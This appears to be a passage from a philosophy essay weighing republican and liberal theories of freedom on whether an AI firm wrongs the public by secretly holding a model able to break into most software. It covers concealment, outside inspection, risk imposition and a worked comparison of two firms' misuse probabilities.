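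Silence is not usually a wrong. Companies, for example, do not owe strangers a list of their inventions. If the firm has a duty to disclose its lead, that duty must come from the power the lead gives it. This suggests that concealment worsens another wrong rather than being a separate one.

Lying about the lead is different from keeping silent about it. If the firm announces that its public model is its best so that people will think their accounts are safer than they are, it intentionally misrepresents their options, which republicans count as interference. The firm would then have wronged people even if it never used its secret capability, and liberals would recognise that wrong too.

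A blameless firm could keep technical details private for security reasons, but it would disclose the lead to a regulator or court that could act on it, and it would answer direct questions truthfully. It would also tell the public roughly what kind of power it held, unless someone independent agreed that even this was too dangerous.

### Refusing outside control

Republicans object to power that lacks outside control, and a firm that refuses such control is choosing to keep that kind of power. The model's benefits do not justify the refusal, since the firm could usually accept inspectors and continue its research. Good faith does not justify it either. Ripstein argues that without public authority, arbitrary individual force prevails "even if people act in good faith". Even if the managers judge fairly what they may do with the model, everyone else is still subject to a judgement that the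 managers make alone.

The managers may answer that the model is their property. Gardner defends giving owners wide authority over their things because a system of private property, as a whole, leads to less waste, caprice and cruelty than the alternatives. But he adds that the system needs limits to keep doing so. Some of the owners' decisions should be independently reviewed, and others should be taken away from them because the stakes are too high to risk even a few unwise ones. The decision whether to break into most of the world's software is a good candidate for the second limit.

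The managers have a better answer: they have not refused any oversight. No inspector has asked for access, no legislator has proposed a rule, and a firm can hardly submit to an authority that does not exist. The authorities that do exist may be untrustworthy, and giving the model to a government that could use it as it pleased would only change who dominates. The fault would then lie with the state, as Pettit's account allows.

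This answer works for a firm that has looked for outside control and failed to find any, but not for one that lobbies against a reporting law, hides the model from inspectors or moves to a country without inspectors. The standard firm falls between these. It has neither resisted control nor sought it, although seeking it would be a small sacrifice compared with deleting the model. It could ask legislators for a rule, or hand one of the model's passwords to a trustee whom only a court can dismiss.

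Of the four charges, failing to seek outside control is the easiest to sustain against the standard firm, because it does not depend on how the firm got the lead or require the firm to give up a model that might be needed for defence. The managers may deserve little blame if the question has never occurred to them, but they would still have a duty to seek outside control, just as someone who takes the wrong coat home by mistake still has to return it.

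A firm could do everything it should and still achieve nothing, because the legislature ignores it and no court will appoint a trustee. It would still dominate the people within its model's reach, but it would be hard to say that it wronged them. Premise 5 would be false of that firm, and those people would have a complaint only against the state.

### Who can complain

Gädeke asks whether a mugger dominates everyone he could shoot or only the person he aims at. We can ask the same about who has a complaint against the firm. The firm is not aiming at anyone, so if only targets could complain, nobody could. Anyone who accepts that unused power dominates must accept that everyone within the firm's reach has a complaint. That includes almost everybody who owns a phone, although people with well-protected accounts have less to complain about.

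Someone with no phone, bank account or computer records is not under the firm's power, but might still have a complaint about the society that others have to live in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that Alex Gourevitch finds in the nineteenth-century labour movement. On this argument, workers who own no land or tools lack freedom even before they have chosen a boss, because they must accept one to live. Similarly, a person who can take part in ordinary life only by coming within the firm's reach is already in a bad position. Since the firm has no power over this person yet, the complaint is against the laws that leave no safe way to take part.

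The model can reach people abroad as easily as it reaches the firm's fellow citizens, so "citizens" in premise 5 is too narrow. But people abroad have no vote in the country that could regulate the firm, and their own governments may have no right to inspect it. Pettit's suggestion that people take their complaint to the state therefore helps them least. Forst, whom Pettit quotes on this point, applies his demand for justification in any social context, "whether national or transnational". If he is right, the firm owes foreigners a justification too, and a law that protected only its own country's citizens from attack would not settle their complaint.

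## How harm-based and risk-based liberal accounts judge the case

Liberals who understand freedom as non-interference can still object to the standard firm, but they have to point to something it has done to people or is likely to do to them.

### Harm

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg made this harm principle more precise in the 1980s. He defined harming people as wrongfully setting back their interests, which means violating their rights by leaving them worse off in something they have a stake in. A shop that wins customers from its rival does no harm in this sense, because it sets back the rival's interests without wronging anyone. Ripstein's stranger, who naps in your bed and leaves no trace, also does no harm in this sense, because the stranger seems to wrong you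 without setting back your interests.

The standard firm hasn't harmed anyone either. Other people's savings, messages and reputations are as they were before it trained its model. Secrecy would not excuse an attack, though. If the firm copied the schoolteacher's messages, it would set back her interest in privacy even if she never found out.

The harm principle permits coercion to prevent harm, so the law need not wait for an attack. Mill thought that people could no longer appeal to liberty once their conduct created a definite risk of damage to others. Poisons have innocent uses as well as criminal ones, and Mill opposed making every buyer obtain a doctor's certificate. But he accepted that the law might make sellers record the buyer's name, the date, the quantity and the stated purpose, which would worry poisoners but hardly trouble other buyers. A duty to report strong AI models to a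 regulator would be similar.

Feinberg added a sliding scale, on which the graver a possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the law may step in, and the more useful the conduct, the more risk other people can reasonably be expected to accept. A model that can break into most software could do grave harm and is also very useful. Even a small chance of misuse could therefore justify a reporting duty, while a ban would need a higher chance.

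Liberals can also accept laws against domination. Beaumont, in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, reads Mill as allowing the just coercion of people who would otherwise dominate others. Such coercion removes one of their options without dominating them. A follower of Mill could therefore support inspectors at the firm, while still requiring some benefit that outweighs the managers' lost options.

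### When a risk wrongs someone

The harm principle sets out when the state may act, but it leaves open whether the firm has wronged anybody by exposing them to a small chance of attack. Philosophers call a risk that never leads to harm a "pure risk", a term from Judith Thomson. In a common example, a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep, the gun does not fire, and you never find out. Most people think the friend has still wronged you.

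One explanation is that the risk is itself a harm. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes two versions of this view. On the first, being at risk makes your life worse in itself, because it frustrates your preferences or sets back your interest in autonomy. On the second, risk is harmful through its effects, such as anxiety. Maheshwari concludes that risk is a harm only in a narrow range of cases. People who have never heard of the firm's model cannot be harmed by anxiety about it.

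Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, observe that if it is wrong to do something, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it. This seems true whatever makes the act wrong, so the wrongness of the risk may need no separate explanation. If reading the schoolteacher's messages would wrong her, then managers who needlessly create a chance that someone will read them may wrong her for much the same reason. This looks like the simplest way for a liberal to condemn an unused lead, but the argument depends on the risk being needless, and the managers will say their research justifies it.

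A right against every risk would forbid almost everything, since anyone who drives a car puts others at some risk. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways out, a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's right and a rule that people may impose risks if they compensate those they expose. Both have serious practical problems. Somebody would have to measure the risk the firm imposes before comparing it with a threshold, and a firm that compensated everyone within its model's reach would have to tell them why it was paying.

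Liberals can also appeal to the ordinary duty to take care. A firm with a dangerous model should protect it from thieves, limit who can run it and record how they use it. Managers who neglect these precautions may wrong people even if they would never misuse the model themselves. The liberal objection is broader than the republican one because it covers every way the model might hurt people. On Pettit's account, a would-be thief does not dominate anybody, but the chance of theft still adds to the risk.

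Concealment can also cause harm in the ordinary sense. Suppose the firm buys shares back from former employees at a price that reflects only its public model. The employees lose money they would have kept had they known about the better one, and the law often treats such a purchase as fraud or insider dealing. If the firm tells a regulator that no such model exists, the regulator may drop an inspection that would have protected people. But a firm can avoid these charges by guarding its model well, trading no shares and lying to nobody. Liberals can then object only to the chance that well-meaning managers will misuse the model.

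### Risk that depends on someone else's will

Some philosophers think people object to more than the size of a risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, discuss residents of Chandler, Arizona, who attacked the self-driving cars that a company was testing on their streets. One couple, whose ten-year-old son was nearly hit by one of the cars, complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in the test. Janitors in San Francisco made a similar complaint early in the coronavirus pandemic, after their contractors sent them to clean offices without telling them that infected people had used the space.

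Maheshwari and Nyholm say that existing theories explain part of these complaints. Aaron James says that people have an interest in avoiding risks they cannot control. Rahul Kumar says that they may legitimately expect others to keep risks within acceptable limits. John Oberdiek says that someone who exposes you to a risk wrongly claims authority over your life and takes away safe options, like a person who lays traps in your path. Maria Paola Ferretti also thinks the problem is lost options, but explains it in terms of negative freedom.

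Maheshwari and Nyholm add that imposing a risk on people dominates them when whoever imposes it can do so at will and with impunity, so that their safety depends on that person's decisions. They count a risk as imposed whenever someone creates or raises the likelihood of something bad happening to somebody else. By training its model, the standard firm raised the chance that someone would break into strangers' accounts. It also decides alone how large that chance will be, and it could probably attack quietly without being punished. Its position is close to that of the contractors, since the people at risk cannot guard against something they do not know about.

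An obvious objection is that people who play frisbee in a park also put strangers at risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that there is a reason against imposing even these risks, but that other considerations often outweigh it, such as the benefit everyone gets from being allowed to drive and to play in parks. They doubt that the janitors' wages or the future benefits of self-driving cars outweigh the complaints in their main cases. The firm can say that its research will eventually produce better products for everyone, but the people at risk have had no chance to say whether the exchange is fair.

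The role of risk in this theory is less clear. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept Pettit's view that power can dominate even when unused. But if the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, the chance of harm seems to add nothing to the charge. If the chance matters, managers can weaken the charge by being trustworthy. *Imposing Risks* also draws on Pettit to explain some wrongful risks as domination, and explains others as exploitation, in which someone takes unfair advantage of another person's vulnerability. The standard firm has taken no such advantage so far.

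### Freedom weighted by probability

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have the most developed liberal account of how unused power affects freedom. They hold that a person is either free or unfree to do a particular thing at a particular time, depending on whether somebody would prevent it, but that overall freedom comes in degrees. To estimate overall freedom, they consider which combinations of actions a person could perform, together or one after another, and weight each combination by the probability that nobody would prevent it if the person tried. A highwayman who demands your money or your life leaves you free to keep either one, but not both.

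Feinberg compared a person's liberties to railway lines. A choice at a junction may lead to a main line with many more junctions or to a siding where the track ends. Someone with great power over you may be able to switch the tracks ahead of you, and your overall freedom depends on how likely that is on each route.

Suppose a journalist wants to keep her messages private and might publish an article criticising the firm. The chance that the managers would expose her messages is one in 1,000 if she publishes and one in 10,000 if she does not. Publishing while keeping her privacy then has a weight of 0.999, and staying silent while keeping it has a weight of 0.9999. Both weights would be closer to 1 without the firm's model, so she has lost a little freedom. If the managers became vindictive and the chance of exposure after publication rose to one in two, the first weight would fall to 0.5.

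Risk-based liberal accounts can explain why the slave of a kindly master is unfree better than republicans sometimes allow. The master may lose his temper, or die and leave the slave to a cruel heir, so interference is more likely than it would be if the slave had no master. The slave may also have to avoid annoying him, which rules out many combinations of actions. Carter therefore holds that liberals and republicans will usually agree about who is freer than whom, even though they define freedom differently. This "equivalent-judgements thesis", as he calls it, depends on an empirical connection between having power over people and being likely to use it, and in the standard case that connection is as weak as it can be made.

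Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson defended a related view in *Freedom from Fear* (2007). Goldwater's *Freedom and Actual Interference* (2020) recounts their opening example, in which a couple would like to paint their house white but a city ordinance forbids it. Goodin and Jackson think it would be too late to say that the couple lose their freedom only when a constable arrives with handcuffs, and too early to say that they lose it whenever there is any possibility that one might come. They conclude that freedom is the absence of probable external impediments to action, rather than of actual or merely possible ones. On this view, the standard firm reduces people's freedom only to the extent that it is likely to misuse its model.

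Goldwater thinks liberals need not rely on probabilities here. A prison wall interferes with a prisoner who sits still all day, and a law interferes with people who never break it. Slavery interferes with a slave in the same way, however kind the master. This reasoning is hard to extend to the firm. A wall would stop the prisoner if he tried to leave, but the firm would not stop anyone unless its managers changed their minds.

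### Pettit's reply

Pettit replied to Goodin and Jackson in *Freedom and Probability* (2008), objecting, as he does against Berlin, that on their view people could make themselves freer by flattery. But *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* describes his own position as "bounded probabilism", which takes account of how likely an agent is to acquire power over people, but not of how likely it is to use power it already has.

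Liberals reply that flattery gains less freedom than it seems to. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, uses Kramer's example of a bully, Barry, who stops Ernest from eating an apple at one o'clock but would let him eat it at six if he spent the afternoon fawning. At one o'clock Ernest is already free to eat the apple at six, since nobody would prevent him from fawning and then eating it, so the fawning gives him no new freedom. Barry still makes him less free overall, because Ernest cannot both eat the apple and spend the afternoon as he likes. This reply works for known power. In the standard case the lead is secret and citizens do not have to flatter anyone, so the only freedom they can lose on this account comes from the small probability that the lead will be used against them.

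Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, go further and argue that if the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody would be free to do anything. At any moment a passer-by could stab you, a waiter could poison your food, or a fellow passenger could push you in front of a train. Their main target is a theory by Christian List and Laura Valentini that resembles republicanism but drops the condition that the interference be arbitrary. They acknowledge that Pettit avoids these everyday cases by requiring that the interferer be able to act with impunity. But they think this leads to another odd result, since a stabbing deprives the victim of freedom whether or not the police catch the attacker.

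Impunity also makes probability matter in Pettit's theory, because no police force catches every attacker and he has to ask how likely punishment is. Lovett and Pettit accept this. They say critics have often mistaken the republican demand for protection against changes of will "for a neglect of probability", and their own demand that institutions reduce a powerful agent's chance of success is about probability.

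### A general with secret missiles

Gerald Gaus proposed a case in 2003 that is very close to the standard one. In it, a former Soviet general in Ukraine maintains a battery of nuclear missiles as a hobby during the 1990s. He never threatens anyone, and the people he could kill have never heard of him. Gaus accepted that these people were less secure than they thought, but he found it absurd to say that they were less free, or that they became freer when the general gave up his missiles.

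*Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* accepts that the general made people unfree. Only his interests and temperament stopped him from launching the missiles, and no institution monitored them. But the paper treats this as a useful result, because a republican who counts such distant threats can use them to find gaps in a society's protections. It also rejects Lovett's condition of a social relationship, arguing that people can depend on somebody they don't know exists.

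Gaus judges that people were less secure, and that is enough for a liberal to demand that somebody take the missiles away. The missiles could kill so many people that even a tiny chance of a launch would count heavily on Feinberg's scale. The dispute is therefore over whether people also had a complaint about freedom, one that would remain if the chance of a launch fell to almost nothing. The firm's model is less destructive than a nuclear battery, but its managers use it every day, which may give them more opportunities to misuse it than a collector has to launch a missile.

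### Cases where probability makes no difference

Liberals have trouble when an unchecked power leaves the chance of interference unchanged. *Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci 2023) quotes an example by Boudewijn de Bruin in which Sue needs to call the lift to reach her flat. In one world, Tania stands in front of the button. She is strong enough to stop Sue, and the country has no functioning law, but she always steps aside. In the other world, there is no Tania. If Tania is certain to step aside, liberals must say that Sue is equally free in both worlds, but republicans say that she is less free in the world with Tania.

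Boccacci also describes cases in which domination might make someone freer on the liberal account. A slave whose master provides plenty of resources and asks for little might be able to do more than if she were freed but left destitute. Similarly, if the firm quietly used its model to repair software that criminals were about to exploit, people's accounts might be safer than before. A liberal who measured freedom only by the chance of interference would then have to say that the firm's unchecked power had made those people freer.

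Boccacci keeps the liberal definition of freedom but says that domination makes freedom less valuable, even when it doesn't reduce the amount. This fits the slave, who can do many things but cannot value them as a free person would, better than it fits the ignorant citizen. The schoolteacher can use her freedom for all her usual purposes with the same satisfaction, so its lower value would have to be something she cannot notice. Accepting that would bring the account much closer to Pettit's.

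### Why the theories often recommend the same laws

These disputes would matter less if both sides recommended the same institutions. Carter and Shnayderman cite Kramer's argument that the best way to make people less likely to use oppressive powers is usually to stop them from accumulating such powers. Moen adds that reliably enforced rights increase liberal freedom as well as republican freedom. Feinberg, a liberal, wrote that having rights enables people to "look others in the eye", which is nearly Pettit's eyeball test.

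They may still disagree about how much protection is enough. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen (2024) points out that protecting people from interference itself requires interference, for example with fences or guards. A theory that demands protection against more possible changes of will has to accept more of this interference as harmless to freedom. No protection covers every possibility, and Moen finds the republican standard too vague to show exactly how much is enough.

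Inspection of AI firms involves the same trade-off. Letting inspectors read logs would restrict managers very little, while banning any internal model stronger than public ones would restrict thousands of researchers, including many at firms that would never have harmed anyone. A liberal would weigh the options the ban removed against those it made more secure. Republicans care about such burdens too, but they would not treat the managers' good record as a reason to do without inspectors.

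### Two firms

An invented example shows where the theories disagree. Firm A has a hidden lead and exceptionally decent managers. Each year there is a 0.1% chance that they will want to misuse the model, and nobody can stop them if they do. Firm B has an equally strong model and worse managers, who have a 10% chance each year of wanting to misuse it, but they need approval from an outside body that blocks nine attempts in ten. The yearly chance of misuse is therefore 0.1% at Firm A and 1% at Firm B.

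If these chances stay the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one misuse in ten years is:

- Firm A: 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1.0%
- Firm B: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

| Account | Which firm is better? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Neither, until one of them attacks | Nobody has suffered a setback |
| Expected harm | A, if the attacks would be equally bad | Misuse is about a tenth as likely |
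| Probability-weighted freedom | A | People's options are more likely to stay open |
| Risk as domination | B on domination, A on the size of the risk | Only B needs somebody else's approval |
| Non-domination | B on power, A on the chance of attack | A's managers would succeed whenever they tried, and B's only one time in ten |

The liberal ranking can change if the outside body also limits the damage. Suppose Firm A would attack ten million people, but Firm B would attack only one million because the body would notice a larger attack. If each firm attacks at most once, the expected number of victims over ten years is about 99,600 for Firm A and 95,600 for Firm B. Firm B would then be slightly better, although it is still far more likely to attack.

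For Pettit, Firm B's advantage is that its managers' ill will is much less likely to hurt anyone. But someone who had to live within reach of one of the two firms might sensibly choose Firm A, which is about a tenth as likely to attack. A republican can agree without giving up the theory, because Pettit accepts that the chance of interference is a separate reason for concern. However, he doesn't explain how to weigh it against the concern about power, so his theory leaves the overall choice open.

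Liberals and republicans would agree about how to improve Firm A. If it needed the same outside approval as Firm B, its yearly chance of misuse would fall to 0.01%, and its ten-year risk to about 0.1%. Replacing Firm B's managers with Firm A's would produce the same result. A liberal should welcome the change of managers more than the new check, because it removes a much larger risk. A republican would say that the change of managers makes people safer without giving them any more control over the firm.

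### Why outsiders cannot estimate the risk

The example stipulates the probabilities, but nobody in the standard case could look them up. People who have never heard of the model have no reason to ask how likely its owners are to misuse it. Even someone who suspected such a firm existed would know nothing about its managers, security or reasons for secrecy.

An observer would learn little from a record without attacks. If the observer knows that a firm is either A or B and thinks the two equally likely, then after ten years without an attack, the observer should put the chance that it is Firm A at only about 52%, because Firm B would also go ten years without an attack nine times out of ten. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1% with 95% confidence would take almost 300 years without an attack. The observer would also have to notice every attack, which is unlikely if the firm copies messages silently.

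The managers know more, but they judge their own future behaviour poorly and have an interest in a low estimate. They may honestly believe that their risk is 0.1% when it is 1%.

Ignorance of the risk does not refute the liberal theories, because people who cross a bridge with a 1% chance of collapsing are at risk even if nobody has inspected it. But a liberal who says that the firm may keep its model as long as the risk is low enough needs someone to find out whether it is, and that person must have access to the firm and no stake in the answer. Liberals therefore have their own reason to want inspectors, since nobody can apply the liberal test without them. The inspectors' power to stop an attack would also matter to a liberal, but only because it lowers the risk.

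### Where the disagreement matters in practice

The accounts differ on when the complaint against the firm begins. On Feinberg's definition, nobody is harmed until an attack occurs, though the law may act earlier to prevent one. If wrongful risk is enough to ground a complaint, it may begin when the firm trains the model without good precautions. On Carter and Kramer's account, people can lose freedom earlier still, because overall freedom depends partly on future interference. If a firm announced a plan to build the model and was likely to succeed, people's future options would already be slightly less secure. Pettit would say that domination begins only when the firm has the ability to interfere and its managers know about it.

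Good character partly answers the liberal complaint, since decent managers are less likely to attack, but how far it does so depends on how long they stay in charge. If new owners with a 5% yearly chance of misusing the model bought Firm A after five years, the ten-year risk would rise from 1% to 23%. Carter and Shnayderman argue that a kind master still makes a slave less free partly because someone less accommodating might replace him. A liberal should therefore ask about the firm's ownership and its rules for appointing managers, as well as about the people now in charge. If the answers were reassuring enough, the liberal would have almost no objection left, while the republican would still object to the absence of an outside check.

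The remedies differ too. Liberals can accept anything that makes an attack sufficiently unlikely or less damaging, including better managers, stronger security, insurance for victims and help for the public to protect its accounts. Ferretti suggests giving people who bear a risk new options as compensation. Maheshwari and Nyholm object that someone with more options may still be at the mercy of whoever imposes the risk. They want people at risk to have some say in the decision, and a way to challenge it and hold the firm to account. Citizens can do none of this until they know about the model, so this remedy requires at least some disclosure, whereas stronger security does not.

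Suppose, finally, that after a year the public models catch up, software makers repair the flaws and the firm can no longer break into anything important. Nobody was hurt, so on Feinberg's definition nobody was harmed. If the firm took needless risks, however, it wronged people as the friend with the revolver did, and its luck does not cancel the wrong. On Carter and Kramer's account, people had slightly less overall freedom during the year because some options were less secure, even though nobody prevented them from doing anything. Pettit would say that the firm dominated people for the whole year. If the managers then published an account of what they had held and how they had guarded it, a liberal would want to know whether the precautions had been adequate, and a republican would also want to know why the firm had not asked for an outside check while it still had the power.
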